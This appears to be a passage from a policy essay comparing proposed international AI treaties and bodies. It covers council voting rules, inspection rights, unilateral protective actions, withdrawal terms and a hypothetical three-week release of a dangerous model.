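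Excluding the suspected state from the vote would not work well in a council of two. If China were under suspicion, the United States would decide alone, and vice versa. Each country would in effect have a right to inspect the other on demand. Arms control treaties have included such rights, but the two countries might not accept one for their most valuable commercial and military technology.

The problem is easier with 15 members. *Article X* of the book's treaty requires a majority of the council, so the suspected state can vote against an inspection but cannot block it alone. In both texts the state must then give access within 24 hours, but the inspectors also need its approval, which could give it a second veto. The drafters expect lists of approved inspectors to solve this. The lists will work if a state cannot withdraw its approval once an inspection is on the way.

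### When one state may act alone

Article XII of both the MIRI agreement and the book's treaty allows a state to act without a vote. A party with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions are a last resort, and states should normally try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. Nearly every alarm about advanced AI would be time-sensitive, so states could easily end up skipping those measures in most cases.

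The effect on a state's willingness to wait for the council can be worked out roughly. Suppose acting alone now would cost the state C, mainly through the risk of retaliation. If it waits, there is a probability v that the council solves the problem at no cost to it. Otherwise it has to act alone later, which costs C plus some extra harm D from the delay. Waiting is better when (1 − v)(C + D) is less than C, which rearranges to

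v > D / (C + D).

If C is 6 and D is 2, the state should wait when the council has more than a 25 percent chance of success. Article XII lowers C because the other parties promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions in response to a justified action. If C falls to 2, the threshold rises to 50 percent. When the suspected state can veto the council's decision, v may be close to zero, in which case the state considering action has little reason to wait.

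The threat of attack could also raise v, because a government that expects its rival to bomb a data centre may prefer to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the right openly strengthens deterrence and lets them set conditions on its use. They also set short deadlines for settling disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling. A state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the council has no deadline, so a suspicious government cannot know how long it would have to wait.

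The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a written promise would not make an attack by one on the other much less dangerous for the attacker. The provision matters more for weaker countries, which have no veto on the council and could not easily strike back. It also makes the emergency power more serious. Both texts presume that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. If the Director-General lowered a limit, a country that let a training run above it continue the next day could become a lawful target.

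The council reviews each action afterwards. In the MIRI agreement, this review also requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself if it had carried out the attack. The book's treaty lets a majority make that finding.

### A release due in three weeks

A hypothetical alarm shows how the designs compare. On day 0, government testers discover that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. An American company plans to release the model on day 21. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

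- The company trained the model within the existing limits. It is still improving the model with further training, but could release the version it already has.
- The model falls short of superintelligence, whose deployment the MIRI agreement and the book's treaty already ban.
- In Forethought's design, the model belongs to the joint project.
- Officials act within a day, except that a WHO-style declaration takes two, as it did for Ebola in 2026. Councils can vote on day 3, and members obey binding decisions.
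- The Montreal-style body already has limits on dangerous models that its members can tighten, and works at the Protocol's usual pace.

| Design | First binding action | Effect on the release | Who can block the action | Who might leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Day 1: order to pause training | Stopped on day 3 if both council members agree to amend the rules | The United States or China | The United States, if its companies bear most of the cost |
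| The book's treaty | Day 1: order to pause training | None by day 21; an amendment takes until day 93 | Probably a council majority for the pause; any party for the amendment | The United States or China, if others outvote it |
| Forethought, release not yet approved | Day 0: no release without a two-thirds vote | Stopped unless members approve it | Nobody, unless enough members vote for release | The United States, if others keep refusing approval |
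| Forethought, release already approved | Day 3: vote to withdraw approval | Stopped if two thirds agree | The United States, or any four founders | Smaller founders, if the United States insists on release |
| WHO-style committee | None; public warning on day 2 | None, unless the American government follows the advice | Nobody can block the warning, but any government can ignore it | Few, since the advice does not bind them |
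| Montreal-style adjustment | About day 400 | None by day 21 | More than a third of members, or half of either group | Few, since they have long warning |

Under the MIRI agreement and the book's treaty, an official can pause training on the first day, so speed is not the main obstacle. But neither text clearly gives that official power over the release of a finished model. Scher and colleagues deliberately left this out because they want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, and they regard controls on the use of existing models as more invasive. The omission matters if testers discover the danger only at the end of training.

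If the drafters extended the 30-day power to releases, an order on day 1 would hold the model back until day 31, ten days after the planned date. The American government could then allow the release by refusing to consent to an extension. Under the book's treaty, eight of the 15 members could keep the order in force even if the United States voted against it.

The decision rule in Forethought's proposed project works best before a model's release is approved, because the default is not to release. Members who are unsure can withhold their votes, and delay favours safety. After approval, the same two-thirds rule makes the release harder to reverse, assuming that withdrawing approval is also a major decision. The main proposal would also give leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres, so one government could shut the centres down without a vote.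 That would stop the project from running the model, but it would also stop everything else there.

The other two drafts also differ in what happens if the agency does not respond. Under the MIRI agreement, a training run that needs approval cannot begin without it. Under Article IV of the book's treaty, the agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, although the agency may extend the period. An overworked agency would therefore delay safe runs under the MIRI agreement and let dangerous ones proceed under the book's treaty.

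A default against release also delays useful models. Suppose a 30-day postponement would cost $1 billion if the alarm were false, while releasing the model would do $49 billion of harm if the alarm were real. By the earlier formula, postponing is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a short pause can be sensible on weak evidence. The same argument doesn't justify a ban of several years, which would cost far more if the alarm were false.

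Withdrawal would probably have no effect by day 21, because a state leaving the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even then, other states could use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence. A government angry about one decision would find it easier to stay and disobey. The strict exit terms could also discourage states from joining, although those that stay out would be cut off from AI chips.

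The result depends heavily on whether the American government agrees that the model is dangerous. If it does, it may be able to stop the company under its own laws, and the international body mainly provides assurance that Chinese companies will stop too. If it doesn't, only a body that can overrule the American government will help, and the government has the least reason to join that kind of body.

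### How AI differs from the older cases

Few countries can build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without stopping anyone else, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. A large majority that lacked either the United States or China would be in the same position as the IAEA Board when Russia and China rejected its decision on Iran. This supports giving both countries a central role, but the case for giving them a veto is weaker because they are also the most likely sources of the danger.

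Companies also act before governments do. Chemical producers under the Montreal Protocol needed years to build plants and sell their output, whereas an AI company can release a finished model in an afternoon. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy, and Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using it is then not feasible. An order to stop a release may therefore be useless if it arrives a day late. An international body would also have to work through national governments, which need laws that let them stop a company at short notice. However, a company can postpone a release without anyone's vote, while no government could postpone the spread of a virus.

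Governments will often dispute the evidence that an AI model is dangerous, and even honest ones could disagree about whether the same test results justify action. Officials can measure an oil shortfall in barrels, and a laboratory can identify Ebola in a blood sample, but AI researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous. Drafters favor compute limits partly because inspectors can count calculations, although the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

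Much of the evidence will also be secret. A company will not want rivals to see its methods, and publishing a test that shows how to make a weapon is dangerous. The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns. The agency in the book's treaty shares information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation. A council of 15 would therefore either vote on a summary it could not check or let more governments see material that could leak. The jury argument for majority voting is weaker here because it relies on independent evidence.

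### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is fast for a negotiation among nearly 200 governments. The WHO's pandemic treaty talks are still unfinished after almost five years. But a year is slow compared with the technology, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed drastically in less time.

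On 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

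In the hypothetical case, other signatories of the Paris Call might receive a warning in the first few days. No one could order a delay under the agreement, and without a common limit each company would judge for itself whether the model was too dangerous to release. The agreement's advantage is that companies signed it themselves, so they can keep their promises without waiting for their governments to pass laws.

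Scher and colleagues also expect cooperation to begin with modest steps. In the second stage of their plan, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Early notice could make up for a slow decision rule. If a developer gave notice and submitted its model for testing 100 days before release, the council under the book's treaty could recommend an amendment that would take effect in time if no party objected. A Montreal-style adjustment would still take effect about 300 days too late.
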